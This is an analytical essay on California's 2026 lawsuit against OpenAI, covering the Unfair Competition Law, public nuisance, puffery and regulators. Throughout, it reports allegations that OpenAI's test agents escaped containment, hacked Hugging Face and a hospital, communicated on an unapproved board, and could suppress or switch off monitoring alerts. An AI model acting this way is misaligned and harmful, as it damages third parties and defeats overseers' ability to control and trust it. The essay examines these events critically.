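International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that no court has ruled on any of this. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge of them. This is a hedge in van Elswyk's sense, and it works as he says hedges do. California's rules of procedure let lawyers plead things they can't yet prove, but a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that she has first made a reasonable inquiry.

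### Which laws does the suit rely on?

The state brings two claims, neither under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. SB 53 could still matter, because a practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

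The older Unfair Competition Law has advantages for the state over SB 53. Under SB 53, a misleading statement has to concern catastrophic risk or the company's framework, and OpenAI could argue that its assurances about testing environments concerned neither. SB 53 also excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts ask whether members of the public were likely to be deceived, and the state doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive them or that anyone in particular believed the claim. An honest mistake can therefore break the law, but a court considers how wilful the misconduct was when it decides the penalty.

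The penalties could also be large, because courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. At that rate, a defendant would need 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for one. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

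The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. If OpenAI had announced in June that its test environments might not contain its agents, it could have better defended itself against the charge of deception, but not against the charge that it endangered other people. A disclaimer can limit a speaker's liability for what it says, but it wouldn't reduce the harm to a hospital whose computers the agents broke into.

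### What did OpenAI assure the public?

In the introduction to its complaint, the state attributes several assurances to OpenAI as a company and summarises them in its own words. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) calls them promises, but as the state describes them, most are assertions about what OpenAI was already doing:

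| Alleged assurance | Kind of statement | What the state says was true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested its experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | Assertion | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack |
| It monitored its models robustly | Assertion, with a vague standard | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| Its test environments were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage | Assertion | The environment was flawed and exploitable |
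| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | Assertion, partly a matter of opinion | OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while experimenting and training |

The state adds that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. That wouldn't make anything OpenAI said false unless it had told the public it was following them.

The exact words and dates will matter a great deal. An assurance about testing might have been true a year before the attack but false by early July. It also matters which models OpenAI was talking about. The state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, so OpenAI may have told the truth if it said only that its "products" had strong protections. The court would then have to decide whether OpenAI's words had encouraged readers to assume, wrongly, that the protections also covered models in testing.

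Camp's test is close to what a court would do here, since judges applying the Unfair Competition Law usually ask how a reasonable member of the audience would understand a statement. OpenAI's explanation of what it meant wouldn't settle the matter, just as a footnote about harnesses didn't settle how readers would understand the ARC-AGI-3 table.

### What did OpenAI know?

The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape. Ignoring signs and missing them are very different faults. If people with authority over testing saw the signs and OpenAI went on describing its oversight as constant, then it lied, by most accounts of how groups lie. If nobody noticed them, OpenAI believed what it said but wasn't watching closely enough to justify the claim. The state doesn't have to settle which happened, because the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require it to prove a lie.

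OpenAI's best defence against the charge of lying is that it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it, but this is also some of the best evidence that the oversight wasn't constant. METR's findings also suggest that it wasn't, since it is hard to see how agents could have exchanged 70,000 messages on an unapproved board under close supervision. The findings are much weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew when it gave its assurances.

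Other evidence bears more directly on what OpenAI knew. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the attack OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important. If the researchers had said so beforehand through the proper channels, Hormio would probably count their view as part of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI could answer that it did plenty of monitoring and the researchers only wanted more. That would be a good answer to the charge that it lied about monitoring its agents, but a weaker one if it had told the public that the monitoring was constant.

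The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The count doesn't show how serious each incident was. International Business Times UK notes that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that opens a web page it wasn't meant to see might count as a loss of control. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which must have led many listeners to picture 79 more attacks like it. Bonta should be more careful, since he is an Attorney General suing a company for misleading the public.

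The state's case is much stronger if many of the 80 events happened before OpenAI gave its assurances and the people responsible for testing knew about them. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models got into non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI knew about it in June.

Some of the state's evidence comes from well after July. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's discovery, published in October, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cites a November research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These findings suggest that OpenAI's monitoring was weaker than people thought, but they can't show that the company knew this before the attack. They matter more for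 what OpenAI says now, because if it repeated an unqualified assurance about monitoring after publishing them, it could hardly claim it didn't know.

If courts treat every weakness a company publishes as evidence that its earlier statements were deceptive, companies will publish fewer weaknesses. It is fair to use the October and November reports as evidence about the safeguards, but not as an admission of what OpenAI believed in the spring.

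### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to pick on OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found. In a statement quoted by Smalley, the company says it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected, and strengthened the safeguards on its research systems. It also says it is working constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state denies this and alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office says detailed questions remain unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

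Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. This makes it fair to question the state's choice of whom to sue, and it may help OpenAI against the charge that its testing was unusually reckless. It doesn't help with the charge of deception, because other companies' failures wouldn't make any false statement by OpenAI about its own systems true. OpenAI's openness since July is to its credit, but the alleged deception came earlier, so that openness is at most a reason to reduce the penalty.

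OpenAI also said the attack was evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". The state might use this phrase, since it suggests that the safeguards in July weren't proper. OpenAI didn't say so directly, and could reply that it was describing a general danger.

OpenAI may also argue that its statements about safety contributed to a public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument when an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it under the same California law over press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations, made to influence customers, count as commercial speech even if they are part of a public controversy. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without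 deciding the question. If the California ruling still holds, it would probably cover a statement that OpenAI monitors its tests, but probably not an executive's opinion about whether AI will benefit humanity.

### When praise is too vague to rely on

Courts don't hold companies liable for puffery, which is vague praise of themselves or their products that no reasonable person would rely on. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the pizza chain Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, because "better" is a matter of taste. The court found that the slogan became misleading when Papa John's used it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's, but Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

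Plenty of what AI companies say is puffery by this standard. The Los Angeles Times quotes Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". A test result could hardly contradict this, and few people would base a decision on it. "Constant oversight" is different, because anyone with access to the records can check whether somebody was watching. "Robust" and "appropriate" fall in between, and OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue they are only praise.

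Context can make vague words specific. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, a federal judge let shareholders sue over the company's statements about its commitment to safety, which it had supported with accident figures. OpenAI's word "robust" will be harder to dismiss if it appeared next to a description of particular safeguards, because a reader would then take it as a judgement about those safeguards by people who had tested them.

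The doctrine makes sense for restaurants, since everyone expects them to praise their food, but for AI safety it has the awkward effect of protecting the vaguest claims. A company that writes "safety is at the heart of everything we do" takes almost no legal risk, while a company that publishes the number of agents it monitors can be sued if the number is wrong. Many vague claims would also count as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Courts can do little about a claim that has no definite content to correct, but customers and legislators can ignore such claims and ask for specific figures, such as the number of agents a company monitors.

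### Other suits and regulators

A few days before California sued, four non-profit organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. They rely on the same law as the state and ask for court orders, not money. The complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack and cites other incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, including a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

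Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that the practice they are suing over lost them money or property. If they allege deception, someone usually has to have relied on the false statement. The California Supreme Court relaxed this a little in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), holding that smokers exposed to a long advertising campaign needn't say which advertisement had misled them. People who heard years of reassurance about AI might use a similar argument, but they would still have to show that they lost money or property. The Attorney General doesn't have to show loss or reliance, so he is better placed to act on false assurances to the whole public.

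The federal government is investigating as well. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An inquiry isn't an accusation. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, which it defines as claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It has also long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before it makes the claim. This rule was aimed at ordinary advertising, but it fits Larkfield's press office well. If the office writes that the model can't help build a weapon and the testers confirm it a month later, the company has still broken the rule, because it had no basis when it spoke. (Separate rules protect a company's forecasts to investors if it gives meaningful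 warnings with them.)

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written while both were still bills, found that New York would give companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and California would give them 15 days.

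A shorter deadline gets regulators information sooner, but a company will often know little after three days. OpenAI needed longer than that to find out that its agents had attacked anyone. Regulators who want prompt reports will have to accept phrases like "we believe" and "we don't yet know". A company that uses them honestly should be able to correct its account later without anyone treating the correction as proof that it lied.
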